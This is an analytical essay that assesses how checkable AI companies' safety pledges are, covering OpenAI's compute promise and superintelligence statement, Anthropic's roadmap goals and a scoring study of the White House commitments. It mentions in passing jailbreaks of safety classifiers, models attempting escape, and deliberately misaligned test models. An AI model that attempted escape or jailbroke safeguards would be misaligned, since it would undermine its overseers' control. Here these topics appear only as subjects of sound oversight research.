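The promise about resources looked much firmer. Solving the problem in four years was only a goal, but OpenAI committed to devote to it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" ("compute" is computing power). The commitment had a percentage, a base and a period, but it was still ambiguous. The Decoder took it to mean 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that day. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include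 chips the company hadn't yet bought.

The team didn't know either. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024, Fortune) quoted a person familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the amount. The promise might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the rest in the fourth.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had 1 unit of computing capacity in the first year and tripled it every year, to 3, 9 and then 27 units. Over the four years it would have 40 unit-years of computing, a unit-year being one unit running for a year.

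| Reading of the pledge | Calculation | Computing for alignment | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the 2023 capacity in each year | 0.05 × 1 × 4 | 0.2 unit-years | 0.5% |
| 20% of the 2023 capacity, held for four years | 0.2 × 1 × 4 | 0.8 unit-years | 2% |
| 20% of all capacity in every year | 0.2 × 40 | 8 unit-years | 20% |

Alignment would get forty times as much computing power under the most generous reading as under the least generous. The words "secured to date" count against the most generous reading. If OpenAI instead set aside 20% of its 2023 capacity for the whole period, alignment research's share of the company's computing power would fall from a fifth in the first year to less than 1% in the fourth, and OpenAI could still have kept its promise as worded.

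Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. What it did receive came through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. Teams could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget rounds, but according to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI had publicly named the team's leaders but had not said who would control its access to chips.

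The team did publish some work, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. Less than a year after announcing the team of about 25 people, OpenAI then disbanded it and moved the remaining staff elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

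Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or for shares they had earned. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then had to take him back. Another said the team had been short from the start. But all of them agreed that the team went without most of what it expected, and Leike's public account supports them, so the evidence for this is good.

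Showing that OpenAI broke its promise is harder. Ten months into a four-year period, the company could still have said that most of the compute would come later. It could also have counted alignment work done elsewhere, because it had dedicated the 20% to "solving the problem" and had written that it expected many teams to contribute. Neither defence is attractive, since OpenAI had disbanded the team it called its "chief basic research bet", but the wording allows both. OpenAI could have ruled them out in 2023 by adding one sentence on how it would count the compute and when it would publish the total.

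OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike on social media, thanking him and writing that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving to "match the stakes of each new model". They put much more weight on rigorous testing of models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. That is a reasonable view of research, but the passages Kahn quotes give no figure for the team's compute.

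OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher after the team ended. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, lists "building an automated AI researcher" and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" among the company's main goals. The system planned in 2023 was meant to specialise in alignment. A system that can do any kind of AI research could also speed up work on the models that need aligning, so how much of its time OpenAI reserves for alignment now matters more.

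### OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that developers should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They accept that competition has benefits, such as giving people a choice and keeping power from concentrating in one company. They worry that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

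They propose two principles for all leading developers. The first is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. For the first threshold, the test should be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

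They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick alongside other evaluations. At each step the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the score is the inverse of the geometric average of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-eight chance would score 8, and a better one that always gave it a one-in-four chance would score 4. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has begun to publish its scores. Israel National News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI publishes the scores despite their value to competitors.

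Perplexity has drawbacks as a measure, some of which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, pointed out when he proposed it a week earlier. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses what a model gains from reasoning step by step before it answers. OpenAI also calculates its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. A perplexity score also doesn't show how a model compares with people, which is what the first principle is about.

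The statement covers few of the items on the checklist. It describes the failure well, and for the first threshold it at least indicates what kind of evidence should count. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Faisal adds that it gives no timetable. The statement leaves it to society to decide how far AI should ultimately surpass human intelligence, without suggesting how society would make that decision.

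OpenAI says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Altman and Brockman call this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make", but it is a preference between two outcomes. OpenAI could train any model without going against it, provided the company believed that people would stay in control.

OpenAI had been more specific about enforcement three and a half years earlier. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that developers might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, though they gave no number either. They also expected the world to need an enforcer like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a certain threshold. Inspectors could track computing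 power and energy use to find such projects, and companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules that the agency might later impose. OpenAI still argues for coordinated evaluation and reporting in its September 2026 paper on standards, so the gap in November may be due to brevity.

Hours before OpenAI's statement appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay that included figures. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. From then on, it would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei admitted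 that this was much shorter than the 60 days he had previously called for.

Fourteen days may be too short to do much good, but an employee or an auditor with access to the records could tell whether Anthropic had waited that long, and critics can compare the figure with 60. Nobody can do either with an "evolving limit". Anthropic's roadmap has dated goals, so it is also easier to check than OpenAI's statement.

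In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) called the statement "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is a fair description of the first principle, because a limit that has no number and can rise over time doesn't yet rule anything out. It is less fair to the second principle, which would restrain developers if anyone set the thresholds. Altman replied to criticism by saying that the statement is a high-level idea and that the details matter. He is right, so the statement should be read as an opening proposal. OpenAI could make it more than a proposal by naming a date for publishing the details.

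### The charge of safetywashing

Critics sometimes accuse AI companies of "safetywashing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", which means making a business look less harmful to the environment than it is. A company can safetywash by publishing statements about safety that require no sacrifice, or by presenting work it would have done anyway for commercial reasons as a contribution to safety. This may help it recruit staff, gain customers' trust and face lighter regulation.

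The charge is partly about motive, which is hard to prove. The Superalignment announcement was also a job advertisement, in which OpenAI told machine learning researchers that "this is your time to make the switch!" People who joined because of the promised 20% have good reason to feel misled if Kahn's sources are right. But OpenAI may have meant the promise when it made it in July 2023, and later found that other teams wanted the same chips.

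The evidence on the November statement is mixed too. In it, OpenAI calls for rules that would also bind its rivals, and makes no new commitment with a date. Yet OpenAI has published scores that its competitors can use, and it says it paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A company interested only in its image could have chosen steps that helped its competitors less.

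Outsiders can use the checklist without judging a company's motives. A plan with no number, date or decision-maker gives them little to hold the company to, whether or not it is sincere. Experts who grade companies' strategies can mark a plan down for missing items without accusing anyone of bad faith, and the company can respond by adding them.

The more specific of OpenAI's two texts did the company more harm. Kahn could report a shortfall because OpenAI had promised a figure. If it had promised "substantial resources" instead, the same refusals would have been an internal budget dispute. A company that cares mainly about its reputation will learn from this to be vague, so readers who criticise broken promises should be at least as hard on plans that contain no promises.

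### Is the research too uncertain for precise plans?

Companies can reasonably reply that alignment is a research problem and nobody can schedule a discovery. OpenAI writes in its statement of principles that it does not assume it can "predict all future challenges in AI alignment solely from theoretical principles". Its Superalignment plan set out a particular line of research, and within a year the company's leaders were emphasising another. If the plan had tied OpenAI to the first, the company would have had to continue with it even if the second was better.

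Precise tests can also go out of date. OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases expecting them to change as it learned more. And a precise target can distort the research it guides. Staff who must raise a catch rate to 95% by December may be tempted to make the test easier, much as a model in training may learn to give answers that its human raters like.

These are good reasons for leaving methods open, but much weaker ones for leaving the rest of the checklist blank, because most of it doesn't require predicting how research will turn out. A company can say how much computing power it will devote to finding an alignment method, who will judge the results, and what it will do if they are bad, all without knowing which method will work. Before a clinical trial, medical researchers don't know whether the drug works, but they routinely write down what they will measure and what would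 make them stop early.

Rules triggered by warning signs suit this kind of uncertainty. An AI Lab Watch post about companies' commitments gives the example of a rule to stop deploying a model once it has demonstrably tried to escape. No company had adopted that rule when the post appeared. A company could do so without knowing why models try to escape or how to fix them. It would only have to define an escape attempt and decide who judges whether one has happened.

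The same website's security recommendations show that a goal can be exact and still let the company choose the method. AI Lab Watch wants companies to become able to put extremely strong security in place quickly, for example within three months. It suggests that this should cost at most $10 billion to set up and $10 billion a year to run, and slow research by no more than 75%. Without the cost limit, a company could meet the goal on paper with measures so expensive that it would never use them.

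A milestone can also be tied to a level of AI capability instead of a calendar date. AI Lab Watch would have companies present their risk assessments to outside auditors by the time AI can triple the pace of research and development. Such a deadline comes sooner if progress is faster than expected. But someone has to measure the pace, and usually only the company has the data. A careful plan could require the audits at that level of capability or by a fixed date, whichever came first.

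AI Lab Watch also says that a company needs a "playbook" for the arrival of AI that could replace top human scientists, including what to do if the company's assumptions are wrong. The playbook could include ideas that are worth trying but shouldn't be depended on, so it is a sensible place for uncertain research. The company can list five methods it hopes will work, as long as it also says what it will do if they all fail.

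An invented rewriting of the Superalignment pledge might look like this:

> We do not know which methods will align systems much smarter than people, and we expect to change ours. Every quarter until 30 June 2027, we will use at least 20% of the number of chip-hours available to us in the second quarter of 2023 to work on this problem, and we will publish the amount. Every six months an outside panel will hide flaws in test models and report how many our best methods find. If two reports in a row show no improvement, the head of alignment will tell the board in writing. Within 30 days the board will decide whether we continue training more capable models, and will publish its reasons.

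This version has less detail about methods than OpenAI's original and no promise of a solution, but an outsider could still tell by the autumn of 2023 whether the company was keeping to it. OpenAI could tighten its November statement in the same way. It could name a perplexity score on a public set of texts and promise not to train a model beyond that score until an outside assessor had confirmed that the company's monitors caught a stated share of planted misbehaviour.

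The objection is partly right, because a precise rule is only as good as the measurement behind it, and the measurements are poor. Perplexity doesn't capture what a model gains from reasoning step by step, so a model could stay within the limit and still be far more capable than the people who set the limit intended. A strict rule based on the wrong measurement might be worse than a loose one, because it would give people false confidence.

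The rule for revision can reduce this danger. A company could let itself tighten a limit at once but loosen one only after publishing its reasons and waiting a month. It could then quickly correct a bad measure that made a limit too lax. Correcting one that made a limit too strict would take a few weeks longer, but outsiders would have time to object before the change took effect.

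## Following dated goals to their deadlines

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Enough of those dates have passed to show how an outsider can follow such goals to their deadlines. Anthropic set the first eight goals on 19 February 2026. Five days later, it introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires a roadmap and replaces some firmer promises with goals.

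Anthropic wants the roadmap's public dates to act as a "forcing function" on goals that need several departments to work together. It also hopes that other developers will copy the goals and publish their own. Anthropic explains in the policy that staff might need this pressure because safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

The goals are not binding, so Anthropic breaks no promise by missing one. It can also change them at any time, though it says it will "strive to avoid" making one less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. But the policy does require Anthropic to keep a roadmap, report whether it achieves the goals, and discuss in its Risk Reports any changes to the roadmap and any goals it failed to meet, so concealing a missed goal would break a promise.

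Anthropic cuts some material from the public version to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full text. GovAI objects that the company is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that a company can have both hard commitments and aspirational goals, but finds no hard commitments in the policy. Both objections are good reasons for outsiders to judge the company's progress themselves.

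Anthropic also stated how confident it was about most of the goals it has since closed. For example, it was "highly confident" of finishing a report on data retention but had only "moderate confidence" in a research goal on finding weaknesses in its safeguards. Without percentages, readers can't calculate how accurate these statements were. They are still useful, because missing a goal the company expected to meet is more worrying than missing a research goal it was less sure about.

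### How to keep a ledger

Anyone can follow goals like these with a simple ledger.

1. Save the first wording of each goal, including the details, the due date and the stated confidence.
2. Log every edit, with its date and the company's reason.
3. When the goal falls due, compare the result with the first wording, even if the company has since changed it.
4. Note who judged the result and what evidence outsiders can see.

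Anthropic publishes two records that make its dated goals easier to follow. *Previous goals* is a public archive of old goals with their earlier wordings, and the roadmap has a log of edits, which had twelve entries by 19 October 2026, five of them from that day. Thezvi's post on the first roadmap gives the same due dates as the archive for three of the goals, which provides a small independent check.

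Saving your own copies is still worthwhile. Anthropic archives a goal once it has completed or "meaningfully modified" it, and the company decides which modifications are meaningful. In October it expanded a large security goal to cover the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform. It logged the addition, but the archive doesn't include the earlier version of the goal.

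A typing error can also make a deadline look extended. In its list of goals dated 5 May, Anthropic gave 15 September as the target for one part of its security research. On 29 July it changed the date to 30 September and explained that the earlier one was a typing error. The log entry of 5 May supports this explanation, because it already had the later date. Someone who had saved only the list would have mistaken the correction for an extension.

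By 19 October Anthropic had archived five of the eight original goals. It judged every result itself.

| Goal | First due date | Edits along the way | Result | Anthropic's status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic declined on 5 May to set a follow-up goal | Completed |
| Security research projects | 1 April 2026 (launch) | More detailed goals from 2 April; one date moved from 15 May to 30 September | Two projects under way by 2 April and prototypes by 30 September, without the planned physical controls | Completed |
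| Roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Framework published on 10 June; Anthropic declared the goal fulfilled on 8 July | Completed |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | Done on 6 October 2026 | Completed |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | One rule reworded on 10 July | Partly done | Retired on 19 October |

### The four goals that Anthropic counts as completed

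The data-retention goal concerned how long Anthropic keeps records of what customers do with its models. The company promises many customers to keep none, which protects their information but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic said it would write an internal report on this by 1 April and finished three days early. In the summary of the goal, it also said it would set new roadmap goals based on the report, but in the details it allowed itself six weeks to either publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't setting one.

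Anthropic announced on 5 May, within the six weeks, that it would not set one. It was already starting a major project on data retention for certain future models, and thought that "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions". That may be true for its staff, but outsiders can't see internal processes. They also can't read the report, so someone keeping a ledger can record that Anthropic finished it on time but not whether it was good.

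The security research goal was to choose and start one to three ambitious projects by 1 April. Anthropic reported on 2 April that it had started two. One was a small copy of its research environment under extreme security, to find out how much the precautions would slow people down. The other was "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that anyone checking them can tell which weights produced them. This would make it easier to catch an intruder who secretly altered the model.

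The first stage of the mock environment was due on 15 May and consisted of a list of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September because it wanted the same people to work on a broader security goal, where it expected a greater benefit. This is a good way to change a goal, because the company announced the delay before the deadline, gave a reason and set a new date.

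By the new date, Anthropic had the list and had gone further by building prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity. But it "did not focus on" the physical security controls, which had been part of the project's description since February. It concluded that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. Comparing a claim like this with the goal's original wording shows what words like "broadly" and "substantive" leave out.

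The signing project went better. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its live systems, and now signs all the text its models produce internally. This has already caught one harmless fault. Anthropic also renamed the technique "inference verification", because it thinks the old name suggested too narrow an approach. A ledger should keep both names so that later readers can tell they belong to the same goal. Outsiders have some technical evidence, since Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page links to a post on the company's progress with provable inference.

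For its policy goal, Anthropic promised to "develop and share" a set of ambitious policy proposals by 1 July. It published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, three weeks early, according to Digital Applied's *Anthropic's AI Policy Blueprint* (2026), and the document itself has a June date. But Anthropic waited until a week after the deadline to log that it considered the framework to fulfil the goal, so readers who go by the date of the log entry could wrongly conclude that the work was late.

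The content broadly fits the goal too. Anthropic had wanted a "regulatory ladder", with requirements that become stricter as the risk grows. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the framework as a roadmap from transparency to government authority to block dangerous deployments. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that fines would depend on a company's global revenue. The scope is arguably a little narrow, because the goal was to manage risks "globally" and Anthropic (2026) wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government, though it invites other governments to adapt the proposals.

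Automated red-teaming is the most impressive of the four results. Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that screen conversations, to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, ways of tricking a model or its classifiers into letting forbidden material through. The goal was to build an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the hundreds of paid participants combined.

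Anthropic compared its automated system with the entries the company received between 20 April and 11 September, using eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, whereas the human contests ran for weeks or months.

The comparison is demanding because the system had to match the best participant on each question, but it is weaker evidence about how the system compares with the participants' collective ability. A crowd may find many different jailbreaks, and a system that finds one excellent jailbreak per question could still miss most of them. The reported test also covers only classifiers for biological weapons, though the goal also mentioned chemical ones. Anthropic judged its findings "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the participants, which was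 the standard it had set in February, and said it would publish a fuller account. Until outsiders can read that account, the ledger should mark this goal as met on the company's evidence.

### The alignment goal

"Upholding Claude's Constitution" was the only goal under the roadmap's alignment heading. The constitution requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity, as Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reported. Anthropic set itself three tasks, due on 1 October:

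- Keep the public constitution up to date with the version it uses internally, by publishing changes within 90 days of any relevant internal update.
- Regularly check a representative sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training for glaring conflicts with the constitution, of a kind that Claude itself could detect, and describe this process in its Risk Reports.
- Assess the alignment of its models using interpretability as well as tests of behaviour, and "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that they are aligned. It would probably do this by trying the assessments on models that it had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

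Anthropic would assess any significantly more capable model before releasing it. If an internal model might pose new risks, the company allowed itself a "reasonable period of time" to assess it after people started using it.

These tasks are all activities, and a company can complete every one and still have a misaligned model. The goal that lists them was therefore weaker than the red-teaming goal, which at least required Anthropic's method to match a human standard. Anthropic described only one result it hoped to reach, that its released models would rarely violate the constitution in glaring ways unless jailbroken. It called this a long-term goal and gave it no date.

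#### The rewording in July

On 10 July Anthropic changed when the 90 days begin. They now start when the company deploys a model trained on the updated constitution, whether internally or externally, rather than when it updates the text internally.

If Anthropic revised the constitution on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 August, the February wording would require it to publish the revision by 30 May, and the July wording by 30 October. Anthropic called the change a clarification. One sensible reason for it is that a draft no deployed model follows matters little to the public. But the new rule allows more delay, so a ledger should record it as a slight loosening. Anyone can make this comparison because the archive has both wordings.

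#### What Anthropic did

Anthropic reported on the goal on 19 October, eighteen days after the deadline. It had kept the public constitution up to date. Its automated assessment measured how well models followed the constitution, and the company published the results for every model it assessed. Interpretability had become an important part of the assessments, and evidence from it appeared in all recent system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes about each new model. The company did not say whether it had assessed every internal model within a reasonable time.

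Anthropic fell short of its red-teaming goal. It had tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models and published the findings, "though not as extensively as we had intended", and it didn't explain why. In February it had expressed high confidence in the parts of the assessment work that didn't involve interpretability and only moderate confidence in the parts that did. Yet the interpretability work succeeded, and the shortfall came in red-teaming, which seems to belong to the high-confidence group.

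This shortfall affects Anthropic's main argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it hadn't noticed. One of the four supporting claims draws on experiments with training processes deliberately designed to cause trouble, and concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". More thorough red-teaming could have strengthened that claim or shown that it was wrong. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside assessment of the argument, was published the day after Anthropic retired the goal. It covers the Risk Report, however, and nobody outside the company has publicly certified the results on the roadmap.

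Anthropic also stopped routinely checking its training data. It reported that the check had found no problems that the company's other reviews had missed. A more recent run on a sample of data again found nothing. Dropping a check that adds nothing is reasonable, since the staff and computing power could do more good elsewhere.

A check may find nothing because the data is clean or because it fails to detect the problems. This check was designed to find conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so it may miss those that Claude can't. Anthropic could test for this by planting data that conflicts with the constitution in a sample and seeing whether the check finds it, but it didn't mention such a test when it explained its decision. It had also planned to extend its measures to more of its internal models, and a check that is redundant for one generation of models may be needed for the next.

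#### No dated successor

Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" while it reflects on which goals are most effective for alignment. It said it would publish more about its thinking, but gave no date. It kept only the rule about publishing the constitution, in its July wording. In late November the roadmap still listed no dated goal under its alignment heading. The company updated its policy page on 2 December, when version 3.4 was still the current policy, so a reader should recheck the roadmap before relying on this.

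Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the weak red-teaming, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. It also continues to assess its models and publish the results, so retiring the goal did not end its alignment work. But it could have replaced the goal with a narrower one, such as finishing the red-teaming by the spring, or at least named a date for publishing its new thinking. On the day it retired the goal, it added two dated policy goals to replace the one it had completed in July.

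The timing makes the gap more serious. In the roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI systems will automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". By then it expects to have accomplished most of its goals, including "consistently implementing systematic alignment audits and other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution". Anthropic kept this expectation in the roadmap when it retired the goal that was supposed to meet it.

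Events then moved faster than the roadmap had anticipated. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it had met its automated research threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and did not claim to have observed the full acceleration in current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators at METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though they agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards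 thinking that those models had not crossed it.

Anthropic's policy promises alignment audits at this threshold but leaves their details to the roadmap. Anthropic removed those details three weeks before announcing that it had reached the threshold. It still promises to assess models, but outsiders no longer have a date or a detailed public standard to compare the work with.

### Counting the results

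Anthropic's own count is four goals completed and one retired. It doesn't describe any of the five as missed.

A strict count needs a rule set in advance. Suppose a goal is met only if the company did everything in the original detailed wording by the original deadline, and partly met if it did most of the work but was late or left something out. Where the summary and the details differ, the rule uses the details. By this rule, Anthropic met three goals: data retention, the policy proposals and automated red-teaming. It partly met the security research goal, because it postponed one stage by four and a half months and left out the physical controls. It missed the alignment goal, although it did much of the work.

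A stricter reader could score the goals by their summaries instead. The data-retention goal would then be only partly met, because Anthropic set no new goals. The policy goal might also lose a mark because the framework is mainly American, and the red-teaming goal because the reported test left out chemical weapons. If so, no goal would be fully met. That seems too harsh, since it treats a small difference in scope like a failure to do the work. But the score depends heavily on the scoring rule, so anyone who publishes a score should also publish the rule.

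Either way, a count gives an internal report on data retention the same weight as the company's only alignment goal, which matters much more when judging an alignment plan. Anthropic did well on this roadmap overall, but its clearest miss was in the area that matters most for alignment.

### The goals still open

Five goals had dates still to come in early December 2026. Three date from February, and Anthropic added the two on policy in October.

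| Due date | Goal | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | Publish a proposal on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators |
| 1 January 2027 | Fully automated attack investigations | Build a system that investigates misuse with little or no human help, starting with possible cyberattacks on some products |
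| 1 January 2027 | Moving toward "eyes on everything" | Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats and worrying behaviour |
| 15 January 2027 | Policy framework on the pace of AI development | Publish a proposal, or explain why it decided not to |
| 1 July 2027 | "Leveling up across the board" | Achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements |

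The best time to decide what would count as success is before the due date. Outsiders can easily check the two policy goals, because the result will be a public document. They will have to rely on Anthropic's account for the other three, and two of these are vaguely worded. Almost any progress would count as "moving toward" monitoring everything, and a "strong majority" of the improvements could mean 60% or 90%. An employee with the full roadmap could ask now which percentage the company means.

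The policy goal due on 15 December concerns embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) already outlines possible laws on both embedded assessors and the pace of AI development. Anthropic might decide that this essay fulfils one or both policy goals, just as it decided in July that a framework from June fulfilled the earlier goal.

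Each goal's original wording can be used to test whether Anthropic met it. For the December goal, Anthropic promised to cover how evaluators are funded, what access they need and how to protect their independence. An essay that its author calls "an early outline" would meet the goal only if it answered all three questions. The January goal is easier to meet because Anthropic could simply explain why it has no proposal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that goal within days of its publication, so there is an outside record of the date if Anthropic later changes it.

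The ledger should also include the due date of the next Risk Report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered the last one on 14 August, so the next is due by about mid-February 2027. In it, Anthropic must discuss changes to its roadmap and any goals it missed, and readers can then see whether it counts the alignment goal as one of them.

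## Scoring a company's record across many promises

A ledger works well for one company and a handful of goals. To compare many companies on dozens of promises, outsiders turn the promises into scores. They choose which promises to count, break each one into indicators that a scorer can mark, gather evidence, mark each indicator, and weight the marks. Choices at every step can raise or lower a company's score, and some can change which company ranks first.

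For example, companies told the White House in 2023 that they would empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse and other harms. That promise is too vague to score directly, but a scorer can check whether a company has named such a team and published evidence that the team has adequate resources or authority. Two scorers are more likely to agree on a yes-or-no mark than on a graded one, but a graded mark can distinguish a company that barely passes from one that excels.

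The evidence can also be hard to find. In an early exercise, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies' published safety policies against the British government's recommendations, giving Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%. The centre complained that Anthropic had spread its answers over several web pages.

### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The paper split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on every one, making 480 judgements in all.

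Two of the researchers marked all 480 independently and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team then settled the rest. Two people marking at random would agree about half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. The researchers attributed the disagreements mainly to the commitments' vague wording and the uneven detail in the companies' documents.

The scores are based only on what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not on press reports or leaks. A company got a zero on any indicator for which there was no published evidence, or too little. The results therefore show what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, not everything they had done by then or what they do now.

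OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13.3%. The average was 53% in the longer version of the study, cited here, and 52% in the abstract of Wang and colleagues' conference version. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

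| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Secure model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
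| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The companies did worst on securing model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. But Wang and colleagues also published a detailed results table in which the average is 23% and only ten companies scored zero. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company that gets all three points by default in that table because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. Without Palantir, the average would be 18%.

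Default points also explain much of the 92% for marking AI-generated content. A company with no audio or image models got all four points automatically. Palantir's 14 points in the detailed table gave it 47% overall, but seven of them were default points. On the 23 indicators that applied to it, it scored 30%. Leaving out indicators that don't apply would have been fairer, because a company shouldn't get credit for a promise that doesn't require it to do anything.

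Some of the other marks are debatable. OpenAI got its point for advancing safety research by writing its Preparedness Framework, which is a policy. Adobe got no point because the scorers did not count its fairness research as safety research. Meta got a point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations. The scorers noted that encryption on Meta's platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company also did things that undermined those steps.

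A company's score depends as much on which promises are counted as on how each one is marked. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge was not one of the White House commitments, so the shortfall that Kahn's sources described did not affect the company's score. A high score on one list of promises is therefore weak evidence that a company keeps its promises in general.

Some companies had already published more favourable accounts of their own record. Meta, for instance, said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits, but the scorers gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, though it had not said that the bounty covered its AI systems.

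Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and that each apply only to companies for which it makes sense. They also want each company to report publicly on what it has done, for example six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken on each.

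### When a company says nothing

Suppose a company meets 18 of 30 indicators. It has published evidence for 12 of those and nothing about the other six, perhaps because the details would help thieves. Its published documents also show the 12 indicators it does not meet. Its score depends on how the scorer treats the six indicators it has published nothing about.

| Treatment of silence | Calculation | Score |
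|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 12 ÷ 30 | 40% |
| Leave those indicators out | 12 ÷ 24 | 50% |
| Assume that the company complies | 18 ÷ 30 | 60% |

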